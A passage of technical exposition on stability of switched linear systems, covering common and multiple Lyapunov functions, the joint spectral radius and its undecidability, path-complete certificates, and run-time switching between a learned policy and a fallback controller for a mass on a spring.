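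Polyhedral and piecewise quadratic Lyapunov functions have the same limitation. *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems* (Ahmadi and Jungers, 2015) shows that, for any limit on the number of facets or quadratic pieces, some pair of matrices of a fixed size is stable under arbitrary switching but needs more. A computer search that limits these numbers in advance will therefore miss some safe pairs. Path-complete certificates, which combine several simple functions, offer a systematic way to enlarge the search.

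The worst-trajectory method avoids the search for a common Lyapunov function, but it depends on the geometry of the plane, where a trajectory that circles the origin passes through every direction in a fixed order. *Stability and Bifurcations of Planar Switched Linear and Homogeneous Systems* (2026) extends the idea to more planar modes. Under an additional assumption, it is enough to study trajectories that switch only on certain rays from the origin.

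### Structural conditions

Some families of matrices have a common quadratic Lyapunov function because of their algebraic structure. The simplest case is matrices that commute, meaning A₁A₂ = A₂A₁. The order of the factors in the solution formula then does not matter, so if the system has spent a total of T₁ seconds in mode 1 and T₂ seconds in mode 2, its state is e^(A₁T₁) e^(A₂T₂) x(0), however many switches occurred. Since both modes are stable and at least one total grows without limit, the state converges to zero.

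Lin and Antsaklis give a two-step method for finding a common Lyapunov function. The first step is to solve A₁'P₁ + P₁A₁ = -I for P₁, and the second is to solve A₂'P₂ + P₂A₂ = -P₁ for P₂. The function V(x) = x'P₂x is then a Lyapunov function for both modes.

Requiring the matrices to commute is very restrictive. For the mass on a spring, two different controllers of the form u = -kx - dv never give commuting matrices.

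A weaker requirement is that one change of coordinates makes all the matrices upper triangular, with zeros below the diagonal. For example, the controllers u = -2x - 3v and u = -3x - 4v both give a loop with an eigenvalue of -1. With z = x + v, the first gives dz/dt = -2z and the second gives dz/dt = -3z, while dx/dt = -x + z in both cases. So z decays under any switching signal, and x then follows it to zero. In larger triangular systems, the last variable decays by itself, the one before it then decays because its input does, and so on up to the first.

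Suitable coordinates can be difficult to find, but Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of switched systems*, give a condition that engineers can check on the original matrices. The condition is that the matrices generate a solvable Lie algebra. It uses the bracket [A, B] = AB - BA, which measures how far two matrices are from commuting. The Lie algebra of a family consists of its matrices, all their repeated brackets and all linear combinations of these. It is solvable if repeatedly replacing it with all linear combinations of the brackets between its members leaves only zero after finitely many rounds. By a theorem of Sophus Lie, the matrices of a solvable family become triangular in some common, possibly complex, coordinates. The paper then constructs a common quadratic function by choosing large enough weights for the variables one after another. For nonlinear modes, the same test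 on the linearized modes proves stability near the target.

This condition is fragile. If the stiffness of the second controller in the example rises from 3 to 3.1, then dz/dt = -3z - 0.1x, so z no longer decays independently of x, and the loops no longer share an eigenvalue. The structural argument fails, although the switching remains safe. A common quadratic function that falls strictly in every mode still falls after any sufficiently small change to the modes. Liberzon and colleagues note that stability survives small perturbations, but families with a solvable Lie algebra are so rare that arbitrarily small perturbations destroy solvability.

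Engineers know masses and friction coefficients only to a few digits, so they can seldom rely on such an exact coincidence. They can start from a structured pair and calculate how large a deviation its common Lyapunov function tolerates, or solve the matrix inequalities directly. A theorem by Agrachev and Liberzon establishes the limit of the algebraic approach. Shorten and colleagues report that the theorem covers some Lie algebras that are not solvable. For every Lie algebra it does not cover, some family of stable modes generates that algebra and can diverge under switching.

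### When one mode is a neural network

With a learned policy as one of the modes, there is no matrix A₁ to put into these tests. The definition of a common Lyapunov function still applies, and it places a condition on the policy's action at each state. For the spring's mass under any force u, the function V = 4.5x² + 2xv + v² changes at the rate

dV/dt = 9xv + 2v² + 2(x + v)u.

The policy shares this function with the two d = 2 controllers if its force makes the expression negative at every state other than the target. When the mass is at rest at x = 1, any force towards the target is enough. When the mass passes the target at speed 1, the braking force must exceed 1. When it is at x = 1 and moving outward at speed 1, the force towards the target must exceed 2.75. Where x + v = 0, V falls regardless of the force.

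This condition requires a model of the machine but not a formula for the network. The model is necessary because the effect of a force on V depends on the mass. If engineers know the mass only within a range, the inequality must hold for every value in that range.

Even if the inequality holds at every tested state, the network's output could violate it between those states unless the engineers also have a bound on how quickly that output can change. The range of stiffnesses found earlier gives a simpler sufficient condition. If the policy's force always has the form -kx - 2v, where k may vary with the state but stays between 0.76 and 8.24 with some margin at both ends, then the decision module can switch among the policy and the two d = 2 controllers in any order and at any speed without causing instability.

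The condition is especially strict near the target. If the network applies even a small force when the mass is at rest at x = 0, the mass moves away, and no common Lyapunov function can exist. Engineers can then require V to fall only outside a small neighborhood of the target, which proves that the mass comes close to the target but not that it settles there.

The first candidate to try is the fallback's own Lyapunov function V, since it is already proven to fall in that mode. If V rises under the policy at some states, a different function may still fall in both modes. In the spring example with d = 2, the energy of the stiff loop, 2x² + ½v², rises under the soft controller whenever 3xv exceeds 2v², yet the two loops have a common Lyapunov function. If no common function exists, the converse theorems imply that some switching signals break the uniform guarantee, and the decision module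 must exclude them.

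## The joint spectral radius and the limits of deciding stability

The searches in the previous section can prove safety, but an unsuccessful search leaves the question open. For controllers that act in discrete steps, safety depends on a single number, the joint spectral radius. No algorithm can decide in every case whether this number is at most 1, and computing it accurately can take impractically long.

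### The fastest growth per step

In discrete time, each step multiplies the state by the active mode's matrix, so the state after k steps is the starting state multiplied by a product of k matrices. The joint spectral radius ρ of a set of matrices is the fastest growth rate per step over all such products:

ρ = lim (max ‖Π‖)^(1/k) as k → ∞.

The maximum is over all products Π of k matrices from the set, and the norm ‖Π‖ is the largest factor by which Π can lengthen a state. Another measure of length would change the norms by at most a constant factor, whose kth root tends to 1, so ρ would be the same. For a single matrix, ρ is the ordinary spectral radius. Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang introduced the general definition in 1960.

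The system is uniformly exponentially stable under arbitrary switching exactly when ρ < 1. If ρ < 1, there is some length t at which every product has a norm of at most 0.9. Any longer signal splits into blocks of t steps, and each block shrinks the state by at least 10%. Conversely, uniform exponential stability bounds the norm of every product of k matrices by Me^(-βk). The kth root of this bound tends to e^(-β), so ρ is at most e^(-β), which is below 1.

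Take the matrices

M₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and M₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

M₁ sends the state (a, b) to (2b, 0), and M₂ sends it to (0, 2a). Applying either matrix twice in a row gives zero, so both have spectral radius 0. Alternating between them from (0, 1) gives (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0), (0, 16), doubling the state's length at every step. Neither matrix can more than double the length of any state, so no other switching signal produces faster growth, and the joint spectral radius ρ is 2.

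This argument combines an upper and a lower bound that hold for every set of matrices. For any length k, ρ is at most the kth root of the largest norm among the products of k matrices. If one of these products has spectral radius r, repeating it makes some starting state grow by an average factor of r^(1/k) per step, so ρ is at least r^(1/k). In the example, single matrices give only 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 2. The product M₁M₂ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] has spectral radius 4, which raises the lower bound to √4 = 2. Every product of length 3 has spectral radius 0, so a longer product does not always give a better lower bound.

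For the spring with friction 0.1, if the decision module can change controllers once a second, alternating every second multiplies the swing by 1.64 every two seconds, so ρ is at least √1.64, or about 1.28. We can find an upper bound by measuring the state's length as √(2x² + v²). One second under the soft controller multiplies this length by at most 1.28, and one second under the stiff controller by at most 1.31, so ρ lies between 1.28 and 1.31.

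The best lower and upper bounds found so far both converge to ρ, so an algorithm can compute ρ to any accuracy by trying longer and longer products. If ρ is above 1, some lower bound eventually exceeds 1, and if ρ is below 1, some upper bound eventually falls below 1. If ρ is exactly 1, the algorithm may run forever. It can also be slow, because two matrices have over a billion products of length 30.

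### Why accurate approximation is hard

Better algorithms can skip many products, but Tsitsiklis and Blondel (1997) proved in *The Lyapunov Exponent and Joint Spectral Radius of Pairs of Matrices* that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute ρ in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrices and the number of correct digits. This holds even for pairs of matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

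The proof translates a logical puzzle into matrices. The puzzle is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they satisfy all m clauses, where a clause is a condition such as "x₁ is true or x₃ is false". Tsitsiklis and Blondel construct two matrices, and choosing one or the other at each step sets the next variable to false or true. After n + 2 steps, the state returns to its starting form, multiplied by the number of satisfied clauses. So ρ is at least m^(1/(n+2)) if some assignment satisfies every clause, and at most (m - 1)^(1/(n+2)) if none does. An algorithm that could quickly tell these two values apart would quickly solve the puzzle.

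For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the two values differ by 0.0025%, and the matrices have 40,501 rows. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast algorithm that is accurate to 1%, although Tsitsiklis and Blondel suggest that a stronger argument might rule out fast algorithms for some fixed error. The theorem also does not imply that any particular small pair of matrices is hard to analyze.

### Why no algorithm can decide whether ρ ≤ 1

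Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) proved in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* that no algorithm, however slow, can decide for every pair of matrices with rational entries whether ρ ≤ 1. They also proved that no algorithm can decide for every such pair whether all its products stay bounded.

The proof starts from a probabilistic automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter moves the machine to a random next state, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. Some states count as accepting. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide, for every automaton, whether some word leaves it in an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold.

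Each letter corresponds to a matrix of probabilities. Blondel and Tsitsiklis add one more matrix, which acts as a restart. It discards the probability outside the accepting states, divides the rest by the threshold and returns it to the machine's starting distribution. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and some nine-letter word reaches an accepting state with probability 0.6. Reading the word and restarting turns a total of 1 into 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Repeating these ten steps increases the total by 20% each time, so ρ is at least 1.2^(1/10), or about 1.018. If no word exceeds the threshold, the total cannot grow from one restart to the next, so all products stay bounded and ρ ≤ 1. An algorithm that decides whether ρ ≤ 1 would therefore also decide whether any word exceeds the threshold.

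This construction may need many matrices, but two larger ones can replace them. The larger state has one slot for each original matrix. The first new matrix applies each original matrix to the contents of its slot, and the second moves the contents of every slot to the next. A signal can then select any original matrix by applying the second new matrix the right number of times and then the first.

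The theorem rules out a single algorithm that decides whether ρ ≤ 1 for every pair. A given pair may still be settled, and the upper and lower bounds do settle every pair with ρ above or below 1. An engineer who wants a safety margin would reject a pair with ρ = 1 anyway. But the theorem also limits what one can know about pairs with ρ > 1. Suppose a formula gave, for any pair, a length N such that if ρ > 1, some product of at most N matrices has a spectral radius above 1. Checking all products up to length N would then decide whether ρ ≤ 1, which the theorem rules out. So there is no general way to calculate the length up to which a tester must check patterns before concluding that none diverges.

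The same difficulty arises with some state-dependent switching rules. Blondel and Tsitsiklis consider systems that use one matrix on one side of a plane through the origin and another on the other side. They show that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether all its trajectories stay bounded. The proof adds two variables, y and v, and uses the sign of y to select the mode. When v is positive, the ratio u = y/v changes to 2u - 1 if u is at least 0 and to 2u + 1 if u is negative. With u between -1 and 1, its successive signs give the binary digits of a number fixed by its starting value. Any sequence of modes can therefore occur from a suitable starting state, even though the switching rule is fixed.

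### The finiteness conjecture

Deciding whether ρ < 1 is a different problem from deciding whether ρ ≤ 1, and the automaton argument does not settle it. Jeffrey Lagarias and Yang Wang conjectured in 1995 that for every finite set of matrices, some finite product attains ρ, as M₁M₂ does in the example. If this finiteness conjecture were true, an algorithm could decide whether ρ < 1 by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a length at which all products have norms below 1, and it succeeds if ρ < 1. The second looks for a product whose spectral radius is at least 1, and under the conjecture it succeeds if ρ ≥ 1. Without the conjecture, the second search could run forever when ρ = 1, because the spectral radii could approach 1 without reaching it.

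Thierry Bousch and Jean Mairesse disproved the conjecture in 2002, and Bochi and Morris (2026), in *A Poincaré-Bendixson theorem for Bebutov shifts and applications to switched systems*, note that it fails for matrices of every size above 1×1. Hare, Morris, Sidorov and Theys gave an explicit counterexample in 2011. Their two matrices are

U = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and αL, where L = [[1, 0], [1, 1]] and α = 0.749326546...

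The number α controls how often the worst sequence uses the second matrix. At α = 1, the fastest growth comes from alternating between the two. As α decreases, the worst sequence uses the second matrix less often. At the chosen value, longer repeating patterns keep improving slightly on shorter ones:

| Repeating pattern | Share of αL | Growth per step |
|---|---|---|
| U, αL | 1/2 | 1.400629 |
| U, U, αL | 1/3 | 1.408876 |
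| U, U, αL, U, αL | 2/5 | 1.409245 |
| U, U, αL, U, U, αL, U, αL | 3/8 | 1.409247 |

The shares are ratios of Fibonacci numbers, and they approach an irrational number, about 0.382. The worst sequence uses αL in exactly this proportion. A repeating pattern uses αL in a rational proportion, so no repeating pattern attains ρ. Dividing both matrices by ρ gives a system in which every periodic signal brings the state to zero, but the joint spectral radius is exactly 1, so the system is not uniformly stable.

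This counterexample does not settle whether an algorithm can decide ρ < 1 for matrices with rational entries, because it is unknown whether such matrices can violate the conjecture. For nonnegative rational matrices, it is enough to settle the conjecture for pairs of matrices with entries 0 and 1, a connection Jungers treats in his monograph on the joint spectral radius. The conjecture holds for all such pairs of 2×2 matrices, and *The finiteness conjecture for 3 × 3 binary matrices* (Mejstrik, 2022) extended this to 3×3 matrices.

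Mejstrik used the invariant polytope algorithm, which finds the exact value of ρ for most sets of matrices. The algorithm starts with a candidate for the worst product and scales the matrices so that this product no longer grows. It then applies every matrix repeatedly, starting from the product's leading eigenvector, and keeps the outermost points. If it reaches a polytope that every scaled matrix maps into itself, no sequence can grow, which proves that the candidate is the worst product. For M₁ and M₂, scaling by ½ and starting at (1, 0) gives the corners (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), and the algorithm stops there.

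Whether ρ < 1 is decidable for rational matrices appears to remain open as of December 2026. In *Characterizations of contracting Hurwitz bisets* (2025), an algorithm for deciding it still depends on some finite product attaining ρ. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 103 groups of results from the release, in theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic and neighboring fields, and none of the groups' titles concerns the joint spectral radius.

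### Periodic signals in continuous time

For continuous time, Shorten and colleagues asked in their 2007 survey whether a system is stable under arbitrary switching if every periodic signal brings its state to zero. The answer depends on the number of state variables.

| State variables | In discrete time | In continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 or 3 | no | yes |
| 4 or more | no | no |

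The negative answer in continuous time comes from Morris, who combines two copies of a borderline planar pair into a system of four 4×4 modes, one for each combination of the two copies' settings. In his explicit example, the second copy runs √2 times as fast as the first. To keep each copy circulating without decay, the signal must change the first copy's mode every 1.81 seconds and the second's every 1.28 seconds.

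Each of the four state variables is the product of one coordinate from each copy, so all four decay to zero if either copy does. No periodic signal can maintain both rhythms, because their ratio is irrational, but two independent clocks, one for each copy, can easily produce the harmful signal. Morris leaves open whether two or three modes would be enough for such an example.

With three state variables, this cannot happen. Bochi and Morris consider a system on the border of instability, after setting aside cases that reduce to fewer variables. They define length so that no mode can increase it and, from every state, some trajectory keeps it constant. In three dimensions, the states of a given length form a deformed sphere. A trajectory that stays on this two-dimensional surface forever must either cross its own path or come arbitrarily close to a state that some mixture of the modes holds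 still. If it crosses its own path, repeating the signal between the two visits to that point gives a periodic trajectory that never decays. If a mixture holds a state still, keeping that mixture constant fails to bring the state to zero. With four variables, the corresponding surface has three dimensions, which leaves room for a trajectory with two unrelated rhythms.

### Certificates that engineers can compute

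Since no method handles every case, engineers compute upper bounds on ρ. If a common quadratic Lyapunov function V satisfies V(Ax) ≤ γ²V(x) for every matrix A in the set and every state x, then ρ ≤ γ. Polynomials of higher degree can give better bounds, but checking that a polynomial inequality holds at every state is difficult. Sum-of-squares methods replace the inequality with a stricter condition, that the difference of its two sides is a sum of squares of polynomials. Engineers can search for such a sum with convex optimization.

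Path-complete certificates use several simple functions instead of one complicated function. Consider the modes

N₁ = [[0.8, 0], [0.8, 0]] and N₂ = [[0, 0.8], [0, -0.8]].

N₁ sends (a, b) to (0.8a, 0.8a), and N₂ sends it to (0.8b, -0.8b). The larger of |a| and |b| shrinks by at least 20% at every step, so the system is stable under any switching. No common quadratic function pa² + 2qab + rb² can prove this. Such a function would have to decrease from (1, 0) under N₁ and from (0, 1) under N₂, which requires 0.64(p + 2q + r) < p and 0.64(p - 2q + r) < r. Adding these inequalities gives 1.28(p + r) < p + r, which is impossible for positive p and r.

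Two quadratic functions are enough to show that the state converges under every signal. Let V₁ = a² + 0.1b² apply when the next mode is N₁, and let V₂ = 0.1a² + b² apply when the next mode is N₂. After a step with N₁, both functions equal 0.704a², which is at most 0.704 times the value of V₁ before the step. After a step with N₂, both equal 0.704b², which is at most 0.704 times the previous value of V₂. The value of the applicable function therefore falls by at least 29% at each step, whichever mode comes next. This gives a bound on ρ of √0.704, or about 0.84, close to the true value of 0.8.

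In general, a path-complete certificate is a graph with a Lyapunov function at each node. Each edge is labeled with a mode and requires that the function at its end node, evaluated after a step in that mode, be no greater than the function at its start node before the step. The graph is path-complete if every sequence of modes appears along some path. The inequalities along that path then bound the growth of the state. The example has two nodes, one for each mode, and each node has edges labeled with its mode to itself and to the other node.

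A larger graph can give a tighter bound. The standard construction assigns a separate function to every recent history of modes. Its bounds converge to ρ, but with six modes and a memory of five steps it needs 6⁵ = 7,776 functions. Ninite and Jungers (2026) show in *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* how to enlarge the graph only where it may help. Their algorithm computes the best bound for a small graph and identifies the tight edges, whose inequalities leave no slack. If a node has at least two tight outgoing edges, the algorithm splits it into one copy for each node that its outgoing edges lead to. Each copy can then have its own function, and the graph remains path-complete.

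The tight edges also show when the bound is exact. If every node has at most one tight outgoing edge, the tight edges that determine the bound form a closed loop. The product of the matrices along this loop grows at exactly the rate given by the bound, so the upper and lower bounds coincide. Ninite and Jungers do not guarantee that the algorithm reaches this condition, and for the pair U and αL it cannot, because no finite product attains ρ.

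In tests on 500 random sets of six 2×2 matrices, the new algorithm never needed a larger graph than the standard construction for the same accuracy, and it needed a smaller one in 46 cases. In one of these, its graph had 36 nodes instead of 7,776. In the case where the standard construction was slowest, the new algorithm took 10.5 seconds instead of 2,165. The standard construction already worked with a small graph for most of the sets, so the new algorithm helps mainly in the few difficult cases.

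### What testing can establish

Suppose the decision module for the spring with friction 0.1 can change controllers every half second. A tester repeats short patterns of half-second steps and records how the swing changes in the long run:

| Repeating pattern | Factor per repetition |
|---|---|
| soft | 0.98 |
| stiff | 0.98 |
| soft, stiff | 0.95 |
| soft, soft, stiff | 0.93 |
| soft, stiff, stiff | 0.93 |
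| soft, soft, soft, stiff | 1.04 |
| soft, soft, stiff, stiff | 1.64 |

Every pattern that repeats after at most three steps makes the swing die out, but two of the four-step patterns make it diverge. If the module can switch ten times a second, the half cycle that drives the spring's divergence lasts 23 steps, and more than eight million sequences have that length.

Random tests can miss the instability even more easily. With M₁ and M₂, a random sequence of 20 steps drives the state to zero unless it alternates perfectly, which has a probability of 1 in 524,288. *Probabilistic Analysis of the Random Spectral Radius for a Matrix Family* (2025) defines the growth rate under random switching as a separate quantity from ρ. For this pair it is 0, while ρ is 2. Tsitsiklis and Blondel proved that no algorithm can approximate the random growth rate for every pair of 49×49 integer matrices, so in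 general it is even harder to compute than ρ.

ρ can be exactly 1 even if every periodic signal makes the state converge, as it is for the scaled version of U and αL. If ρ is above 1, some periodic signal makes the state diverge, but no general formula limits the length of its period. Convergence under periodic signals proves stability only if the same minimum decay rate holds for all of them, whatever their period. For example, if the state shrank in the long run by at least 1% per step under every periodic signal, ρ would be at most 0.99.

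A single diverging pattern proves that arbitrary switching is unsafe. To prove safety, an engineer needs a bound that covers every sequence, such as a common Lyapunov function or a path-complete certificate. Checking all sequences of one fixed length is also enough if each shrinks every possible state by the end, because any longer sequence can be divided into blocks of that length, with at most a shorter piece left over.

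## Multiple Lyapunov functions

A common Lyapunov function covers more switching signals than a decision module with a fixed rule produces, and a guarantee for that module can ignore the extra ones. The method of multiple Lyapunov functions therefore uses a separate function for each mode. Instead of requiring one function to decrease in every mode, it places a condition on the functions' values when the system switches.

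The spring with friction 0.1 shows why such a condition is necessary. Under the switching rule that makes it diverge, each time the soft controller is switched on, its Lyapunov function is more than three times as large as it was the previous time.

### Comparing each function with itself

Branicky (1998), in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems*, gives a condition that excludes this growth. Suppose each mode i has a function Vᵢ that does not rise while the mode is active. The switched system is stable if, for every mode,

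Vᵢ at each activation ≤ Vᵢ at the mode's previous activation.

Vᵢ may rise while other modes are active, as long as it has come back down by the time mode i takes over again.

The proof for two modes uses three circles around the target. Suppose the state must stay within distance R of the target. Choose a radius r small enough that each function is lower everywhere inside it than anywhere on the circle of radius R. A state that starts within r cannot reach R while one mode is active, because that mode's function would have to rise. Choose a still smaller radius s in the same way, with r in place of R, and start within s in mode 1. The state stays within r until mode 2 first becomes active, so V₂ starts below its lowest value on the circle of radius R. Neither function is higher when its mode is reactivated than when that mode first became active, so the state never gets beyond R. Each further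 mode needs one more circle. The argument fails for infinitely many modes, because a mode activated for the first time has no earlier value to stay below.

*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives an earlier, stricter version of the condition. This version compares a function's value at activation with its value when the mode was last switched off, which is usually lower than the value at the previous activation.

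The condition guarantees stability but not convergence, since it allows the activation values to stay the same. Suppose the mass leaves the target at speed 1 under the soft controller and turns around, and the system switches to the stiff controller only on the way back, at about x = 0.30. The energy gained at the switch then equals the energy lost to friction, and the mass returns to the target at speed 1. The soft loop's function is 10.0 at every activation, and the mass swings forever.

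For convergence, Lin and Antsaklis require a mode's function to be lower at the end of an active period than at the end of an earlier one by at least c‖x‖². Here c is a positive constant and x is the state at the end of the earlier period. The function cannot fall below zero, so the drops have a finite sum, and the distances ‖x‖ must shrink to zero if the mode is active infinitely often. If the switching stops, the last mode brings the state to the target by itself.

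### Forbidding upward jumps

A stricter condition requires that, at each switch, the incoming mode's function be no higher than the outgoing mode's. The value of the active function then never rises. Lin and Antsaklis state that the system is exponentially stable if each function also lies between two positive multiples of ‖x‖² and decreases in the region where its mode is active.

Two switching rules for the spring show the difference. Under both, the motion starts at the target with speed 1. The reversed rule uses the stiff controller on the way out and the soft one on the way back. The patient rule switches at the same places as the diverging rule, from soft to stiff at a turning point and from stiff to soft at x = 0, but before switching it runs the soft controller for one extra oscillation and the stiff controller for two.

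| Rule | Time | Switch | Outgoing function | Incoming function | Incoming function at its previous activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 0.77 s | stiff to soft | 5.79 | 2.33 | none |
| Reversed | 2.40 s | soft to stiff | 1.97 | 1.23 | 6.25 |
| Reversed | 3.17 s | stiff to soft | 1.14 | 0.46 | 2.33 |
| Patient | 7.81 s | soft to stiff | 4.60 | 11.5 | none |
| Patient | 14.9 s | stiff to soft | 5.64 | 9.02 | 10.0 |
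| Patient | 22.7 s | soft to stiff | 4.15 | 10.3 | 11.5 |

The active function drops at every switch under the reversed rule and jumps up at every switch under the patient rule. The mass still converges under the patient rule, because each function's value when its mode switches on is about 10% lower than it was the previous time. The patient rule would also fail the 1993 condition, because the soft loop's function is 4.60 when its mode switches off and 9.02 when it switches on again.

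Multiplying one of the functions by a constant does not affect Branicky's condition, which compares each function only with itself. It can, however, create or remove a jump between two functions, so rescaling is worth trying when an upward jump violates the stricter condition. Rescaling does not help with the patient rule, because avoiding an upward jump at the turning point requires multiplying the stiff loop's function by at most 0.40, while avoiding one at x = 0 requires a factor of at least 1.6.

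### Checking states instead of trajectories

Branicky's condition is hard to check in advance because it depends on values along trajectories. The engineer has to know where the state will be when a mode next becomes active, which generally requires solving the equations of motion for every starting state. Lyapunov functions are useful mainly because they avoid this calculation. For the linear spring it is easy, since doubling the starting state doubles the trajectory. For a nonlinear machine, simulations cover only the starting states someone has tried. In the lectures *Stability and stabilization of hybrid systems*, Johansson (2007) calls such stability results strong but "hard to apply in practice" and recommends automated numerical methods.

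When switching depends on the state, the stricter condition avoids the difficulty because both of its requirements concern individual states. Each function needs to decrease only in the region where its mode is active, and the functions need to be compared only on the boundaries where switches occur.

For the reversed rule, a single quadratic function is enough:

V = 2.5x² + 0.1xv + v².

V changes at the rate 2.99xv - 0.1x² - 0.1v² under the soft controller and -3.01xv - 0.4x² - 0.1v² under the stiff one. The soft controller would raise V at some states where xv is positive, but the rule uses it only where xv is negative or zero. The rule uses the stiff controller only where xv is positive or zero, so V falls everywhere, although no quadratic function falls under both controllers at every state.

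The S-procedure is the usual way to include the restriction to a region in the matrix inequalities a computer solves. It adds a term to the rate of change of V that is never negative inside the region, then requires the sum to be negative everywhere. For the soft controller, the term -2.99xv works because it is positive or zero where the controller runs, and adding it to the rate leaves -0.1x² - 0.1v². Outside the region the term is negative, so V may rise there.

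Johansson and Rantzer (1996), in *Computation of Piecewise Quadratic Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, built a general method on this idea. The journal version, Rantzer and Johansson (1998), appeared in the same issue as Branicky's paper. The method divides the state space into regions with flat boundaries and looks for a separate quadratic function x'Pᵢx in each. If region i consists of the states at which no entry of Cᵢx is negative, the function falls there when

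Aᵢ'Pᵢ + PᵢAᵢ + Cᵢ'RᵢCᵢ is negative definite

for some symmetric matrix Rᵢ without negative entries. A similar inequality makes the function positive in its region. On a boundary c'x = 0, the functions of regions i and j agree exactly when

Pⱼ = Pᵢ + ce' + ec'

for some vector e, because the two added terms vanish wherever c'x = 0. All these conditions are linear in the unknowns, so convex optimization software can search for the functions together.

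The spring with the soft controller on the right of the target and the stiff one on the left gives an example without a computer. The boundary is x = 0, where the soft loop's function is 10v² and the stiff loop's is 6.25v². Multiplying the latter by 1.6 makes them equal:

- for x ≥ 0, V = 10.05x² + xv + 10v²
- for x < 0, V = 40.02x² + 0.4xv + 10v²

V falls at the rate x² + v² on the right and 1.6 times that on the left, and it does not jump at the boundary. This proves convergence for every starting state without computing any trajectory.

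Sometimes the modes' regions overlap, and the active mode depends on the past as well as the present state. Johansson and Rantzer consider a system that changes from mode 1 to mode 2 on one line and back on another. Either mode can be active between the lines. Requiring the two functions to agree would be too restrictive, so they require only that the incoming function be no greater than the outgoing one on each switching line. The solver finds two suitable functions, and in their simulation the value of the active function drops at the switches.

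The modes need not be stable by themselves. Lin and Antsaklis give an example with state variables x and y. In mode 1, dx/dt = 10y and y stays constant, so x usually drifts away. In mode 2, dx/dt = 1.5x + 2y and dy/dt = -2x - 0.5y, so the state spirals outward. Mode 2 is active where y/x lies between -0.25 and 0.5, and mode 1 elsewhere. The solver finds the functions

V₁ = 0.1x² - 0.9xy + 41.12y² and V₂ = 4.38x² + 7.66xy + 6.88y².

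Both Lyapunov functions equal 9.93x² on the line y = 0.5x and 2.89x² on the line y = -0.25x, and each decreases along trajectories in its own region. The switched system is therefore exponentially stable.

A failed search for Lyapunov functions does not prove instability. Johansson describes a program that returns only "stable" or "inconclusive", and lists several reasons why it may return "inconclusive" for a stable system. Some stable systems have no Lyapunov function that is quadratic in each of the chosen regions, and the S-procedure can reject a function that would have worked. An engineer can divide the state space more finely and try again, but this adds unknowns.

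### Functions that stop falling for a moment

The spring's energy stops falling at each turning point, so it is not a strict Lyapunov function. For a single system, LaSalle's invariance principle still guarantees that bounded trajectories converge to the target if the function never rises and no trajectory other than the target itself can remain where its rate of change is zero. The soft loop's energy meets this condition because a mass at rest away from the target immediately starts to move.

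Switching can defeat this argument. Take two modes with state variables x and y:

- mode 1: dx/dt = y and dy/dt = -x - y
- mode 2: dx/dt = -y and dy/dt = x - y

In both modes, x² + y² changes at the rate -2y², and each mode alone brings the state to zero. But the average of the modes is dx/dt = 0 and dy/dt = -y, which leaves x unchanged. With fast switching, y stays small because it has little time to grow before the next switch pushes it back, so x² + y² falls slowly. If the modes switch every 0.1 seconds, it falls in the long run by only about 0.2% per second. If the switching keeps getting faster, x² + y² can level off above zero, and x then never converges to zero.

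In 2004, Hespanha extended LaSalle's principle to switched linear systems by restricting the switching signal. The signal must have infinitely many intervals of at least some fixed length τ without a switch, but it may switch quickly between them. The extension also allows a separate quadratic function for each mode, as long as the value of the active mode's function never rises, even at switches. In every mode, the only trajectory along which that mode's function stays constant must be the target.

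The long intervals are enough in the example because one uninterrupted second in either mode reduces x² + y² by at least 13% from any starting state. The value cannot rise at other times, so infinitely many such seconds bring it to zero. If the time between the long intervals also has an upper limit, the convergence is exponential, with the same guaranteed rate for all signals within both limits. The reversed rule for the spring satisfies this requirement, since its controllers run for 0.77 and 1.62 seconds at a time. The simpler function 2.5x² + v², which stops decreasing only when v = 0, is then enough to prove that the mass converges.

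### Enforcing the condition at run time

A decision module can also enforce Branicky's condition while the machine is running, without predicting trajectories. It stores the value each mode's function had when that mode was last activated. Before switching to a mode, it calculates the function's present value and blocks the switch if that value is higher than the stored one. Branicky suggested in 1993 that enforcing such conditions could be used to design stable systems.

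Refusing to activate the fallback could be dangerous, because it may be needed to prevent an accident. With two stable modes, the module can leave switches to the fallback unrestricted and test only the return to the learned policy. In the spring example, the soft controller can serve as the policy and the stiff one as the fallback. If the soft loop's function is 10.0 at the start, the test keeps it at or below 10.0 whenever the soft controller is active. At a takeover, the stiff loop's function is at most about 2.5 times the soft loop's, so it starts at 25 or less and then falls. The mass therefore stays within a distance of 1 from the target and never moves faster than 2, no matter when the takeovers occur. The same ratio of 2.5 determines how long a module without stored values would have to wait between switches.

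Under the diverging rule, the module would return control after 2.32 seconds, but the soft loop's function is then 31.7, so the test fails and the stiff controller continues. If the module repeats the test only when the mass crosses the target, it must wait eight more crossings, or 12.6 seconds, for the value to fall to 9.02. If it tests continuously, it can return control before the next turning point, which comes 3.09 seconds after the start. The value there is only 7.38, because the soft loop's function gives less weight to a displaced mass at rest than to a fast one at the target.

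To also guarantee convergence, the module can require each return value to be at most, say, 95% of the previous one. If there are infinitely many returns, these values fall to zero and the state converges to the target. If there are only finitely many, one of the stable controllers eventually runs without interruption, so the state still converges. The test cannot block the policy permanently, because the fallback steadily brings the mass closer to the target until the test passes.

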